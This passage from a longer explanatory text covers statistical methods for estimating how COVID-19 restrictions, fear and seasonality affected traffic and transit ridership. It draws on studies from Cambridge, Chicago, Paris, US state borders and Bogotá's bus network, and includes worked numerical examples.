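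Comparing traffic with the same week a year earlier can mislead around Easter, because the holiday's date changes. Easter Sunday fell on 21 April in 2019 and on 12 April in 2020, during Britain's first lockdown, so this method compares Good Friday 2020 with an ordinary Friday in 2019. Suppose traffic is normally 100 on an ordinary Friday and 60 on a public holiday, and the count on Good Friday 2020 is 42. The fall is 58% against the ordinary Friday and 30% against a normal holiday. A week later, the method understates the fall, because it compares an ordinary lockdown Friday with Good Friday 2019. If the count is 50, traffic appears to have fallen by only 17%, when it is 50% below an ordinary Friday.

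The Department for Transport compares holidays with other holidays where it can, and omits some days that have no suitable comparison. For example, it left out the bus figure for the public holiday on Friday 8 May 2020. Comparing holidays this way still assumes that a holiday reduces travel by the same proportion in a lockdown as in any other year.

### An expected level from a model

A statistical model can estimate the counterfactual, the travel that would have occurred without the pandemic. Heydari, Konstantinoudis and Behsoodi (2021), in *Effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on bike-sharing demand and hire time*, fitted one to monthly hires of London's public bicycles from July 2010 to February 2020. The model used the weather, the number of hires twelve months earlier and a time trend that could be nonlinear. Hires depended heavily on the season. A month about 5°C warmer than average had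 roughly 170,000 more hires, other things being equal, compared with an average of 785,000 hires a month.

Bicycle hires fell below the expected level in March and April 2020, but from May to December they stayed within the range the model predicted for a year without a pandemic. However, bicycles were out for longer than expected in April, May and June, so people were not simply making their old trips again.

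If the expected range is wide, a count inside it may still be well below what it would have been without the pandemic. To test the model, the researchers left out each year from 2010 to 2019 in turn and predicted it from the others. The predictions explained 69% of the variation in hires, and the 95% ranges contained 86% of the actual values, so the ranges were somewhat too narrow. Predicting 2020 was harder than this test, because the model had only earlier data, whereas for most of the omitted years it had data from both before and after. The method also soon stops being useful, because by spring 2021 the hires from twelve months earlier were also affected by the pandemic.

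### Thirteen sensors in Cambridge

In Cambridge, the traffic sensor data began only ten months before the first lockdown. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire (2021), the city's technology programme installed 15 sensors in May 2019 to study a bridge closure and planned to compare the results with a normal year, but the pandemic disrupted travel in 2020.

*Travel Levels Before and After COVID-19 Control Measures in Cambridge, UK*, by Patterson, Ogilvie and Panter, used 13 of these sensors to estimate how far travel had returned by September 2020. The researchers fitted a separate regression for pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles at each sensor. Each regression included a sudden change at the lockdown, a gradual recovery after it and another change when schools reopened, with temperature, rainfall and hours of daylight as proxies for the season. The researchers then estimated daily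 traffic for four months as if all had the same weather, daylight and mix of weekdays, and compared September 2020 with September 2019 and February 2020.

Motor traffic was close to its old level at many sensors, except on roads near the station and where the council had closed the road to cars. Walking and cycling mostly remained well below it, whichever month served as the reference. At some sensors, though, the choice of month changes the answer a lot. The adjusted counts below come from the study's *Supplemental Material 1*, with the percentages worked out from them:

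| Sensor | Sept 2019 | Feb 2020 | April 2020 | Sept 2020 | Change from Sept 2019 | Change from Feb 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles, sensor 4 (near the station) | 9,112 | 7,846 | 1,594 | 6,626 | −27% | −16% |
| Motor vehicles, sensor 6 | 14,627 | 13,516 | 5,423 | 13,972 | −4% | +3% |
| Cyclists, sensor 11 | 5,106 | 4,748 | 1,623 | 3,616 | −29% | −24% |
| Pedestrians, sensor 12 | 236 | 165 | 185 | 169 | −28% | +2% |

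The two reference months differ even though these counts are supposed to be already adjusted for the season. At sensor 4 the model estimates a downward trend of about nine vehicles a day, which over five months accounts for roughly the whole gap. But the model estimated this trend mainly from the months between May and the following March, when the days were mostly getting shorter and colder, so a real decline would look much like an ordinary autumn. Webel warns in *Challenges and Recent Developments in the Seasonal Adjustment of Daily Time Series* that analysts of daily data easily confuse the yearly cycle with the trend, even in fairly long series, because such a long cycle resembles a slow drift.

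Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment for trends is incomplete and that weather may be a poor substitute for the season. They also compared the raw counts for September 2019 and September 2020, which needs no seasonal model, and got similar results. The April figures are less reliable because the sensors started recording after Easter 2019. The only Easter in the data therefore fell during the lockdown, and no model could separate their effects.

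### When the weekly pattern changes

Weekly cycles are easier to estimate than yearly ones because each year of data contains 52 of them, but the pandemic changed them too. Suppose weekday traffic falls from 100 to 50 in a lockdown, and Sunday traffic falls from 60 to 42. Before the pandemic, an analyst could model Sunday traffic as weekday traffic minus 40 or as 60% of weekday traffic, and both models fitted perfectly. In the lockdown, the first model predicts Sunday traffic of 10 and the second predicts 30, both well below the actual 42.

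The error also affects adjusted data. To remove the weekly cycle, the analyst raises each Sunday figure to its weekday equivalent, either by adding 40, which gives 82, or by dividing by 0.6, which gives 70. Weekdays are at 50, so the adjusted series jumps every Sunday, and somebody will probably mistake the jump for a recovery in travel.

A state-space model lets the weekly pattern change by treating the level of travel and each weekday's deviation from that level as hidden quantities that can drift. It updates its estimates with each day's figure. 4liberty.eu's *We Had Joy, We Had Fun, We Had Seasons in the Sun* applied such models to Slovenian electricity use from January 2018 to May 2020, and to Apple's driving and walking data for Slovenia, Austria, Germany, Romania, Serbia and Sweden from 13 January to 31 May 2020.

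Slovenian electricity use fell in the spring of 2020 but kept its weekly pattern, whereas in the Apple data both the level and the weekly pattern changed. In Germany, requests for walking directions on Saturdays went from 29 points above the underlying level in mid-January to 6 points above it in late May, on a scale where 13 January is 100. Sunday requests went from 18 points below the underlying level to 3 below. In many of the countries, the level had returned to its winter peak by late May, but the weekly pattern still resembled the lockdown pattern. The study concludes that the disruption to the weekly pattern lasted longer than the disruption to the level.

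The level had recovered only relative to January, and May is normally busier, so the recovery was less complete than it looked. The Saturday peak in January probably came partly from people looking up unfamiliar places, such as the restaurants Healy mentions. Many of these places were closed in spring, so the weekly pattern of requests may have flattened more than the weekly pattern of travel.

The electricity result does not hold everywhere either. Webel found that the gap between the highest and lowest day of the week in Germany narrowed when the lockdown began, then returned to normal by the end of August. Part of the difference may come from how the pattern was measured. The Slovenian model uses logarithms, so a constant pattern means constant ratios between days. Webel measured the gap in terawatt-hours, and that gap shrinks when the total falls, even if the ratios stay the same. But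 German weekday peaks also fell to an unprecedented level for spring, while the Sunday lows stayed within the range of earlier years.

### Freezing the old pattern or learning a new one

Anyone seasonally adjusting a daily series in 2020 had to decide whether the new weekly pattern was part of the cycle to be removed or part of the shock to be measured. Daniel Ollech of Germany's central bank had to make this decision for the distance driven by trucks on toll roads, for which he had daily data from 2005 to April 2021. The difference between working days and weekends had shrunk, at least for a time. In *Novel data sources for business cycle analysis and seasonal adjustment*, Ollech treated this change as part of the shock. For 23 March to 30 August 2020, he removed the cycles and holiday effects he had forecast from data up to 22 March. For later dates, he again estimated them from all the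 data.

In the example above, keeping the old deduction of 40 gives an adjusted Sunday of 82, while re-estimating the deduction as 8 gives 50, the same as a weekday. The new deduction gives a clean estimate of the weekday level but hides the fact that Sundays held up better than weekdays. The old deduction shows this change, although it makes the series jagged. Adjustment with frozen factors can therefore measure how far travel departed from its old pattern, provided that the old pattern would otherwise have continued.

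Ratios suited the monthly truck index better, but Ollech used deductions for the daily index because ratios would have inflated many unusual days. Holidays needed their own terms, and so did the days around them. Good Friday lowers the index by about 100 points and Easter Monday by 117, but the index is also about 20 points lower on the Thursday before and the Tuesday after. The state-space study found a significant Easter effect in 2020 for driving in Germany, but not for Austrian or Slovenian requests. Applying the usual Easter correction to the Austrian data would therefore have adjusted for a dip that the study did not find.

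*Handling Shocks*, a page in the manual for the open-source forecasting program Prophet, uses data from a pedestrian counter in central Melbourne. With its default settings, Prophet treats the lockdown drops and the rebounds after them as part of the long-run trend. Entering the lockdowns as one-off holidays removes most of this effect from the trend. If the analyst then estimates separate weekly patterns before and after 21 March 2020, the busiest day is Friday in the first period and Saturday in the second. This method requires the analyst to know the date of the break, and it assumes that the new weekly pattern stays the same from then on, both in and out of lockdown.

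### One pandemic year

The yearly cycle leaves much less room for such repairs. Write travel in month $m$ as

$$y_m = L \times S_m \times R_m$$

where $L$ is the winter level, $S_m$ is the yearly pattern and $R_m$ is the effect of the restrictions. One pandemic year supplies twelve monthly counts, but there are twelve unknown values of $S_m$ and up to twelve of $R_m$. If the analyst takes $S_m$ from earlier years, the calculation is easy. July's count of 100, with $L$ at 100 and $S$ at 1.15, gives an $R$ of 0.87.

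Now suppose that families who would have flown abroad drive to holidays in their own country instead, so that without any other restrictions July traffic would have been 25% above winter. Then $R$ is 0.8, and the count is still 100. More counters on the same road or hourly instead of monthly counts would not help, because they all record the same July. Data from another July might help if the restrictions had ended and the new holiday habits had not. The sudden drop and return in traffic from a two-week closure are easier to identify, because the yearly pattern barely changes in two weeks. Ollech puts the minimum for estimating a day-of-the-year effect at two years of data, and usually wants three or more.

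Comparing places that differ at the same moment can partly make up for having few years of data. *Inferring Mobility Reductions from COVID-19 Disease Spread along the Urban-Rural Gradient* (Paltra, Dehning and colleagues, 2025) used phone data from all 400 German districts for the 52 weeks from March 2020 to March 2021. Its model multiplies each district's normal time away from home by separate factors for disease, temperature, school holidays and public holidays. The disease factor combines the effects of government orders and people's own caution. In the median district, it fell to 0.77 in the spring of 2020 and 0.82 the following winter. Time away from home was about 11% higher in summer than in winter, while school holidays lowered it by 4% and public holidays by 3%.

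A winter temperature factor of 0.95 and a winter disease factor of 0.82 together reduce time away from home to 22% below its level in a week of average temperature without disease. The same winter week is 27% below a summer week without disease, which has a temperature factor of 1.06.

The school holiday estimate is fairly well founded, because holidays fall at different times in different German states, so some districts had school while others did not. The effect of temperature is harder to estimate, because the whole country warmed as infections fell in the summer of 2020 and cooled as they rose again. Paltra and colleagues assume that a change in one factor does not cause a change in another. If people went out more in warm weeks because meeting outdoors felt safer, the temperature estimate includes that effect, so the 11% is not the ordinary seasonal difference.

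The model also misses a rise in time away from home in late November and early December 2020. The researchers suggest that people did their Christmas shopping early because they expected a stricter lockdown, which the government announced on 13 December. If so, the rise came from an interaction between the season and the expected lockdown, and a model that multiplies independent factors has no term for that interaction.

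## Separating the effects of overlapping restrictions

School closures, stay-at-home orders and fear of infection are among the causes written as $z$ earlier, which hardly vary in an ordinary year. They varied in 2020, so analysts could in principle estimate their effects. But most of them changed within the same few weeks. Governments closed schools, cancelled events and told people to stay at home while infections were rising and many operators were cutting services.

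The usual way to divide the fall in travel among these causes is a regression. For place $i$ on day $t$, it is

$$\ln y_{it} = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k R_{k,it} + \gamma I_{it} + \delta S_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y$ is travel, with the weekly and yearly cycles removed, and $\alpha_i$ is the normal level of travel in place $i$. Each $R_k$ is 1 while restriction $k$ is in force and 0 otherwise. $I$ is the level of infection, $S$ is the supply of transport services, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Because the equation uses the logarithm of travel, a $\beta$ of −0.1 means a fall of about 10%, and a $\beta$ of −0.7 means a fall of about 50%.

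### Two measures a week apart

Suppose a government closes schools after 19 ordinary weeks and orders people to stay at home one week later, and both measures then last another 19 weeks. The two indicators differ on only 7 of the 273 days, and their correlation $r$ is 0.95. This correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9025} \approx 10.3$$

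The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if the two measures had varied independently.

The regression's separate estimates for the school closure and the order depend entirely on the one week when schools were closed and the order was not yet in force. If rain reduces travel by 5% that week, the estimated effect of the school closure will be about 5 points too large and that of the order about 5 points too small. The estimated combined effect stays the same because it comes from comparing 19 weeks with 19 other weeks.

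If daily travel varies by about 10% around its average, the 95% margin of error is 2.4 points for the combined effect and 7.6 points for each measure alone. These margins are too narrow, because the calculation treats the seven days of a wet week as independent. Having ten times as many weeks of data before and after would reduce the margin for each measure only from 7.6 points to 7.4.

Analysts sometimes avoid the wide margins by entering one measure at a time, but this biases the estimates. Suppose closing schools changes log travel by −0.05 and the order changes it by −0.45. A regression on school closures alone gives −0.05 − 0.95 × 0.45, or −0.48. A regression on the order alone gives −0.50. Both estimates look precise, but each includes nearly the whole combined effect of the two measures.

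### People who stayed at home before anyone told them to

Fear of infection causes a different problem, because many people cut their travel before any order. Goolsbee and Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) used phone locations to count customers' visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April, and a considerable part of the drop came before most stay-at-home orders took effect.

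Governments also issued orders because infections were rising, so an order usually arrived just as people were becoming more afraid. Unless $I$ captures that fear fully, the estimated effect of the order includes some of the effect of fear. When Goolsbee and Syverson regressed visits only on whether an order was in place, the coefficient was −0.714, a 51% fall in visits. Controlling for deaths in the county changed it to −0.545, a 42% fall. But deaths in the county are a rough measure of fear, because many counties had weeks without any even though people there had seen the news from elsewhere.

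The service term has a similar weakness, because operators may have cut services after ridership had fallen. This is less of a problem in Chicago, where the transit authority deliberately kept frequencies and routes almost unchanged.

### School closures in 25 countries

Kallidoni, Katrakazas and Yannis (2022), in *Modelling the relationship between covid-19 restrictive measures and mobility patterns across Europe*, compared the effects of school closures, stay-at-home orders and international travel controls in 25 European Union countries. They used Apple's data on requests for driving and walking directions from February 2020 to February 2021. Each of their models predicted a day's requests from those on recent days, those on the same weekday in earlier weeks, and one restriction. They concluded that school closure was the most important restriction and that stay-at-home orders had no significant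 effect.

That conclusion rests on a count of models. The researchers fitted a model for every combination of country, mode, restriction and four training periods, 600 in all, and kept the 40 that were statistically significant and forecast reasonably well. School closures appeared in 18 of these, travel controls in 12 and stay-at-home orders in 10. The orders therefore had a significant effect in some cases, including driving in France and walking in Italy. Each restriction could have appeared up to 50 times, once for each combination of country and mode. Even if these cases were independent, the difference between 18 and 10 would not be significant at the study's own 5% level.

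The study also modelled each restriction separately, although school closures correlated strongly with most other measures. It gave recommendations the same value as orders, so advice to stay at home, a night curfew and a full lockdown all counted as 1.

Could the timing alone have put school closures ahead? Suppose that no restriction has any effect, and that fear alone lowers travel from 100 towards 40. The fear begins on the day schools close, and each day travel falls by a fifth of the remaining distance. The stay-at-home order follows a week later. All 40 models use the change from one day to the next, minus the same change a week earlier:

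| | Travel | Change from the day before | Minus the change a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day schools close | 88 | −12 | −12 |
| Day of the order, one week later | 50 | −2.5 | +9.5 |
| One week after the order | 42 | −0.5 | +2 |

The simplest model of this kind estimates a restriction's effect as half the difference between the last column's figures for the day it starts and a week later. Closing schools seems to lower travel by about 11 points, and the order seems to raise it by about 4. If the order had come first, the model would have attributed the 11-point drop to it instead.

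Timing could thus have produced the European ranking, though this does not prove that it did. Closing schools does remove some trips, including those of parents. But Kallidoni and colleagues point out that school closures usually came early, marked the start of the dangerous period and frightened people, so their school coefficient may partly measure the effect of fear on travel.

They found no usable models for Sweden or Finland, which relied mostly on recommendations. The models could not link travel in these countries to the restrictions, but people there may still have changed how they travelled. Kallidoni and colleagues cite research from Japan, where trips fell by 45% in Tokyo and 27% in Osaka without a mandatory curfew.

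### Chicago's missing passengers

Chicago's transit data go back to 2001, so researchers there could estimate a counterfactual for each station. Liu, Osorio and Ouyang (2021), in *Literature Review and Data Analysis on the Impacts of Prolonged Events*, did this for 140 rail stations with a Bayesian structural time series. Like the state-space model of Slovenian electricity use, it splits a series into hidden parts that can drift:

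$$r_t = \mu_t + \gamma^{w}_t + \gamma^{m}_t + \beta^{\top} x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

In the model, ridership $r_t$ is the sum of a trend $\mu_t$, a day-of-the-week effect, a month-of-the-year effect, the effects of holidays in $x_t$, and chance. The model is Bayesian, which means that the analyst starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it with the counts, so the forecast is also a distribution. The analyst uses only counts from before March 2020 and forecasts later ridership by continuing the earlier trend and cycles. The loss on any day is the forecast minus the actual count, divided by the forecast.

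The method assumes that the old trend would have continued. In a test on ordinary data, its forecasts of daily ridership were off by an average of 21% per station. An error of that size matters little when a station is nearly empty. If 15 passengers remain out of an expected 100, the estimated loss is 85%. If the correct forecast was anywhere from 79 to 121, the actual loss is between 81% and 88%. With 60 passengers, the same error means the loss could be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

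Liu and colleagues then used deaths, Google searches for "covid", and two indicators to explain the losses. The first indicator represented remote work and learning. They had no dates for individual employers and schools, so they applied it from the governor's school closure order of 17 March 2020 until the data ended a year later. Its estimated effect was an average loss of 70%, and it was significant at every station. The second represented the city's stay-at-home orders, in force from 26 March to 3 June 2020 and again from 16 November to 22 January. Its estimated effect was a loss of 2.5%, and it was significant at 55% of stations.

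An indicator that switches on at the start of the pandemic and stays on measures the combined effect of everything that lasted, including closed offices, shut theatres and any steady level of fear. This problem does not come from collinearity between the two indicators, whose correlation is only about 0.17. The 2.5% for the stay-at-home orders is their additional effect after controlling for deaths, which were also high in roughly the same months.

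In the 2021 study, the researchers concluded that executive orders, rather than people protecting themselves, caused most of the loss in ridership. Osorio, Liu and Ouyang (2022), in *Executive orders or public fear*, extended the analysis to buses and attributed most of the loss to remote work and learning. This description is safer because an employer can send staff home without an order. The 2021 researchers also expected, partly from their review of earlier epidemics, that ridership might recover once the restrictions ended, though they warned that some riders might keep working from home. In September 2022, after the restrictions had ended, ridership was still only about 60% of its old level, so a large part of the 70% loss did not depend on an order remaining in force.

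In a second study, *Quantifying Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Ridership of CTA Rail*, Liu, Osorio and Ouyang (2023) replaced the permanent indicator with measured causes. They used regression to relate ridership losses at 130 stations and on 62 bus routes to infections, vaccinations, stay-at-home orders, unemployment, petrol prices, crime, fare discounts and workplace occupancy. The occupancy figures came from Kastle, a company that tracks activity in its clients' offices. Occupancy was significant at every station and on every route. At the average station, each percentage point of office workers who returned restored about 0.8% of normal ridership. Stay-at-home orders accounted for a loss of about 4%.

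That 4% is hard to interpret because an order can also empty offices. If the order lowers occupancy by 40 points, at 0.8% a point, ridership falls by another 32%. The order's full effect is then 36%, but the regression attributes only 4% to the order and the rest to office occupancy. If employers would have sent everyone home anyway, 4% is right. The regression fits equally well in both cases. The distinction may not matter for predicting ridership, as long as somebody can predict occupancy.

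The two Chicago studies also used different dates for the orders, although both cite the city's website. The orders were in force for 138 days in the first study and 570 days in the second (26 March to 31 October 2020 and 16 November 2020 to 31 October 2021). The studies' estimates of 2.5% and 4% therefore describe different things.

Some of the other results look odd. Higher crime was associated with smaller ridership losses, and higher petrol prices with larger ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that collinearity may have reversed the signs, but they also offer behavioural explanations, such as crime rising when more people are out. Collinearity can also distort coefficients whose signs look sensible.

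The fare discounts began on 28 May 2021 and stayed in force until the data ended a year later, so their indicator only separates the days before that date from the days after it, like the remote-work indicator in the first study. The 2023 regression attributes a recovery of 5–7% of ridership to them. A later version, *COVID-19's Impacts on Chicago Transit Authority Rail and Bus Ridership* (Liu, Osorio and colleagues, 2025), finds them significant at 84% of stations and on 67% of bus lines and calls them strongly effective. They may have been, but they began during a general recovery, so a convincing test would need some stations or riders to get the discount before others.

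Light, Osorio and colleagues (2025) support the finding on offices in *How COVID-19 impacted Chicago Metra's ridership loss and recovery*. They also identify remote work as the main cause of weekday ridership losses on Metra, the region's commuter railway. They find that better service encouraged recovery, though an operator may also add trains because passengers are returning.

The team's account of fear has changed. The first study gave it a small part, but in *Tracking transit's recovery* (Reel, 2026), Ouyang says that "the first year was about fear, for sure" and that the fear faded rather quickly. Osorio and colleagues' estimates, as summarised in the 2023 report, fall between these two accounts, attributing 18–21% of the losses to fear at the start and 1–3% by the end of the first year.

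### Letting the effects change in Paris

All these regressions give a restriction one fixed effect for the whole period. Moreau, Côme and colleagues (2024), in *A Regression Mixture Model to understand the effect of the Covid-19 pandemic*, let the effects change. They used daily entries to rail stations in Paris and its suburbs from 2017 to June 2022. Their model sorts the stations into clusters and divides each cluster's history into periods, called segments, with separate coefficients. In cluster $k$ and segment $s$, the expected number of entries at station $i$ on day $t$ is

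$$\mu_{it}^{k,s} = m_{k,s} + \sum_l \alpha_{l,k,s}\, x_{l,it}$$

where $m$ is a base level and the $x$ variables include weekends, holidays and the three French lockdowns. Because the lockdowns have their own terms, the model can explain a temporary collapse without starting a new segment. It keeps new segments for changes that these terms cannot explain, such as a different working week.

The fitting procedure estimates the clusters, segments and coefficients together. It first calculates how likely each station is to belong to each cluster, and each day to each segment, given the current coefficients. It then re-estimates the coefficients with these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The analyst chooses the number of clusters and segments. The researchers also had to limit each transition between segments to less than three months, because otherwise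 the segments blurred into each other.

In a follow-up study, *How Has the Paris Rail Public-Transportation Network Recovered After the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Moreau, Côme and colleagues (2025) found that weekday trips had decreased in most clusters. Tuesday had replaced Thursday as the busiest day. At stations where weekdays and weekends differed strongly, Friday had become the quietest weekday, which the researchers attributed to teleworking.

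This is good evidence of a structural change, but it does not separate the effect of lockdown orders from the effect of fear. The lockdown coefficient measures how much ridership during a lockdown differed from ridership in the rest of the segment, whatever the reason. If people were most afraid then, the coefficient includes the effect of their fear. The model also assumes that effects are additive and constant within a segment.

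### Two sides of a boundary

Comparing places that imposed restrictions at different times can remove some of the effect of shared fear. Illinois issued its stay-at-home order on 20 March 2020, Wisconsin waited until the following week, and Iowa never issued a general one. Moline and Rock Island in Illinois are in the same urban area as Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa, so people on both sides of the state border presumably heard the same news and had similar worries.

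Suppose visits to shops fall from 100 to 37 on the Illinois side, which is under the order, and from 100 to 40 on the Iowa side, which is not. Both sides share the fall to 40, so the order's estimated effect is the further drop from 40 to 37, or about 7%. Goolsbee and Syverson made this comparison across the country by adding a separate term for every week in every commuting zone, an area within which people commonly travel to work. Each term accounts for whatever affected the whole zone that week. With these terms included, the coefficient for the order shrank from −0.714 in the simplest regression to −0.076, which corresponds to a drop in visits of about 7%.

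They then tested the result. It was nearly the same in zones where one side never had an order (−0.068) as in the others, where only the dates could differ (−0.080). When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5%, close to the 8% fall under the orders. People did not rush to the shops the week before an order, and the average distance they travelled to a business did not rise, so few seem to have crossed the boundary to shop. Visits to the busiest fifth of businesses fell by over 70%, against about 45% for the quietest fifth, as expected if customers were avoiding crowds.

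The design assumes that without the order, visits on both sides of the border would have changed by the same proportion, and that the order did not affect visits on the other side. The second assumption is more doubtful. If the Illinois order frightened people in Iowa, or closed the Illinois offices where some of them worked, visits would have fallen on both sides, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect. Goolsbee and Syverson call their estimate an upper bound because cross-border shopping would inflate it, but these spillovers would make it too low.

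The comparison also removes the effect of every restriction that both sides shared. If schools closed in the same week throughout a commuting zone, the effect of the closures is in the common term, together with the effect of fear. The 7% is therefore the effect of adding a stay-at-home order to the restrictions already in force. The rest of the 60% was not all voluntary, although Goolsbee and Syverson mostly describe it that way.

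The 7% figure also does not contradict the Chicago results, because the phone data cover customers' visits to shops, restaurants and similar businesses but leave out employees' commuting, which makes up much of Chicago's transit ridership. An order could have little effect on shopping and a large effect on commuting, or the reverse.

Even when places are affected on different dates, changes in the weather can distort a before-and-after comparison. *When crisis hits*, a study of bike-sharing, compared daily trips in eleven American cities before and after each city's first known infection. Trips fell in most of them but not in Boston and Chicago, where the weather was getting warmer. The common weekly term in a boundary comparison removes this problem because both sides of a street have the same weather.

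### From one wave to the next

Even a correct estimate from the first wave can lead to a wrong forecast in the second. If the government brings back both measures in the earlier example, a forecaster can use their combined effect, which can be estimated well from first-wave data. If it brings back the order but keeps schools open, the forecaster needs the order's separate effect, which can be estimated only poorly from those data.

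The effect of an order can also change over time. In a group of 100 people, 60 might stay at home in the spring out of fear. If an order raises this to 80, the number who go out falls from 40 to 20, a cut of 50%. By autumn, only 20 might stay at home without an order. If the order again raises the number to 80, it cuts the number who go out by 75%. If people are tired of restrictions and it raises the number only to 30, the cut is 12.5%. An analyst who knew the spring effect exactly would still not know which cut to expect in autumn.

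In Greece, Kallidoni and colleagues could not predict travel in the second wave from travel and restrictions in the first. They obtained significant models only after adding autumn data to the training set. In Bulgaria, travel fell sharply in the spring, when there were few infections, but people travelled a lot in the second wave despite many infections. A model fitted to the spring response to infections would have predicted far too little travel in the second wave.

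The relation between infections and traffic also changed over time in Florida. Jahan, Bhowmik and Eluru, in *Evaluation of Freeway Demand in Florida during COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied 3,957 traffic detectors on four interstate highways. Traffic dropped by 46% in March 2020, dipped slightly during the August surge in cases, and showed no response to the December surge. The researchers had no usable data on restrictions, so they used months and districts as substitutes. Their model can therefore show that the relation changed, but it can't separate the effect of looser rules from the effect of people no longer worrying.

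The American boundary estimate was much more stable. Goolsbee and Syverson repeated their comparison for the summer of 2020, when many states lifted their orders, and for the following winter, when several brought them back. Visits rose by about 7.7% where orders ended and fell by about 8.9% where they returned. These tests used less detailed policy data, and the winter rules were looser than the spring ones and sometimes only advisory. The similar figures could mean that the strictness of an order matters little, or that looser rules happened to meet a stronger response. Either way, the stable estimate covers only the small difference between neighbours. A transport forecast also has to predict the much larger change they shared, which is in the common weekly terms, and these cannot be estimated for future weeks.

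## Short-term forecasts tested before and during the pandemic

Short-term forecasts start from recent counts, which already reflect any fall in travel, so they should have performed better in 2020 than four-step models did. Several research teams have tested this by running the same forecasting methods on ordinary and pandemic periods and comparing the errors.

### Fourteen models for Bogotá

Bogotá's TransMilenio is a bus rapid transit system, in which buses run in their own lanes and stop at stations like a metro's. Before the pandemic it carried over 2.5 million passengers a day. In *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark*, Caicedo, González and colleagues (2023) used daily passenger counts from 147 of the system's stations from August 2015 to May 2021. They fitted models to the counts up to the summer of 2018 and tested them on the rest, which included a national protest in November and December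 2019 and more than a year of the pandemic. Each model used three weeks of counts to forecast the next seven days.

Two of the five methods are statistical. ARIMA forecasts from recent counts and its own recent errors, and SARIMA adds a repeating seasonal cycle. The other three are neural networks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats past counts as a list with no order in time. The convolutional network (CNN) detects patterns at fixed intervals, here seven days. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the counts in order and retains information from earlier ones.

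The researchers tried both static training, which fits a model once and leaves it fixed, and online training, which refits it whenever new data arrive. They also fitted both a separate network for each station and a single network for all 147. Their software for ARIMA and SARIMA allowed only online training, one station at a time, which left fourteen combinations.

To compare them, the researchers used the mean arctangent absolute percentage error. For a count $y$ and a forecast $\hat{y}$, the error is

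$$\arctan\left(\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}\right)$$

averaged over all stations and all seven forecast days. Some examples:

| Passengers | Forecast | Percentage error | Arctangent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 200 | 100% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 100 | 900% | 1.46 |
| 0 | 100 | infinite | 1.57 |

Small errors score almost the same as ordinary percentage errors, but no error can exceed $\pi/2$, or 1.57, so one closed station can't dominate the average. A forecast that is too low scores at most 0.79, the score for forecasting no passengers at all, but one that is too high can score up to twice that. The measure therefore heavily penalizes a model that forecasts normal ridership during a lockdown.

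Caicedo and colleagues then used a regression to separate the error on an ordinary weekday from the extra error in the pandemic. Adding the two gives the pandemic totals in this table:

| Ordinary error → pandemic error | Static, one station | Static, all stations | Online, one station | Online, all stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | | | 0.15 → 0.29 | |
| SARIMA | | | 0.11 → 0.30 | |
| MLP | 0.08 → 0.90 | 0.13 → 0.71 | 0.08 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.37 |
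| CNN | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.48 | 0.14 → 0.31 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| LSTM | 0.09 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.22 | 0.09 → 0.21 |

The best model in the pandemic was the LSTM with online training on all stations. Its error was 0.090 in ordinary conditions and rose by 0.119, to about 0.21. The paper's summary table lists the rise, 0.12, as the total error, which makes the model look only slightly worse in the pandemic, although its error more than doubled. The error of the static single-station models rose by an average of 0.75, to 0.83. If the error were the same at every station, 0.83 would mean forecasting about twice as many passengers as there were.

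The static single-station MLP was among the most accurate models in ordinary conditions but the least accurate in the pandemic. An agency choosing a model in 2019 would have had no warning of this. It would also have had little reason to use extra computing for online training, which barely improved the LSTM in ordinary conditions.

Refitting also took time to work. The online models with one network per station needed about three months for their errors to settle, and the all-station LSTM needed a month and a half. Online training hardly helped during the protest, probably because the protest ended before the models could learn from it. The LSTM's error rose by 0.24–0.25 with static training and by 0.22–0.24 with online training.

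Some of the pandemic error arose because all the models assumed that every station was open, so they kept forecasting passengers at stations that had closed. On a day when 5% of stations are closed, those stations alone raise the average error by about 0.07. The operator presumably knew which stations it had closed and could have set their forecasts to zero by hand.

### How fast a model should learn

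The static models failed badly even though they too received the latest three weeks of counts, which were all pandemic counts by three weeks into the lockdown. They probably failed because they were fitted to ordinary years, when ridership usually drops because of a holiday and returns the week after. For example, a model fitted to those years might forecast 70 passengers plus 30% of last week's count. This gives 100 after a normal week of 100, and close to normal after a holiday. But if ridership falls to 20 and stays there, the model forecasts 76 every week. Refitting can correct this because the new data include weeks of 20 that follow other weeks of 20.

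Refitting can't help on the first day of a lockdown, because every count the model has comes from before it. How quickly it should learn after that is a harder question. Huang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Learning from Yesterday's Error*, leave the model itself alone and add a correction to its forecasts, which they update every day:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\delta_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the correction on day $t$, $e_t$ is that day's count minus the uncorrected forecast, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old correction to keep. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.7 gives the same weighting as in the Willoughby example, with 30% on the newest information.

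Suppose the model has been forecasting 100 passengers when a lockdown cuts the true average to 50. On the first day, the forecast is 50 too high, whatever the value of $\alpha$. After seven updates, it is still about 4 too high if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and about 35 too high if $\alpha$ is 0.95.

A low $\alpha$ therefore looks better, but counts also vary by chance, and a fast correction copies yesterday's chance variation into today's forecast. Suppose the model's bias drifts by random daily steps with variance $v^2$, and chance variation has variance $\sigma^2$. The mean squared error then settles at

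$$\frac{v^2}{1-\alpha^2} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\alpha}$$

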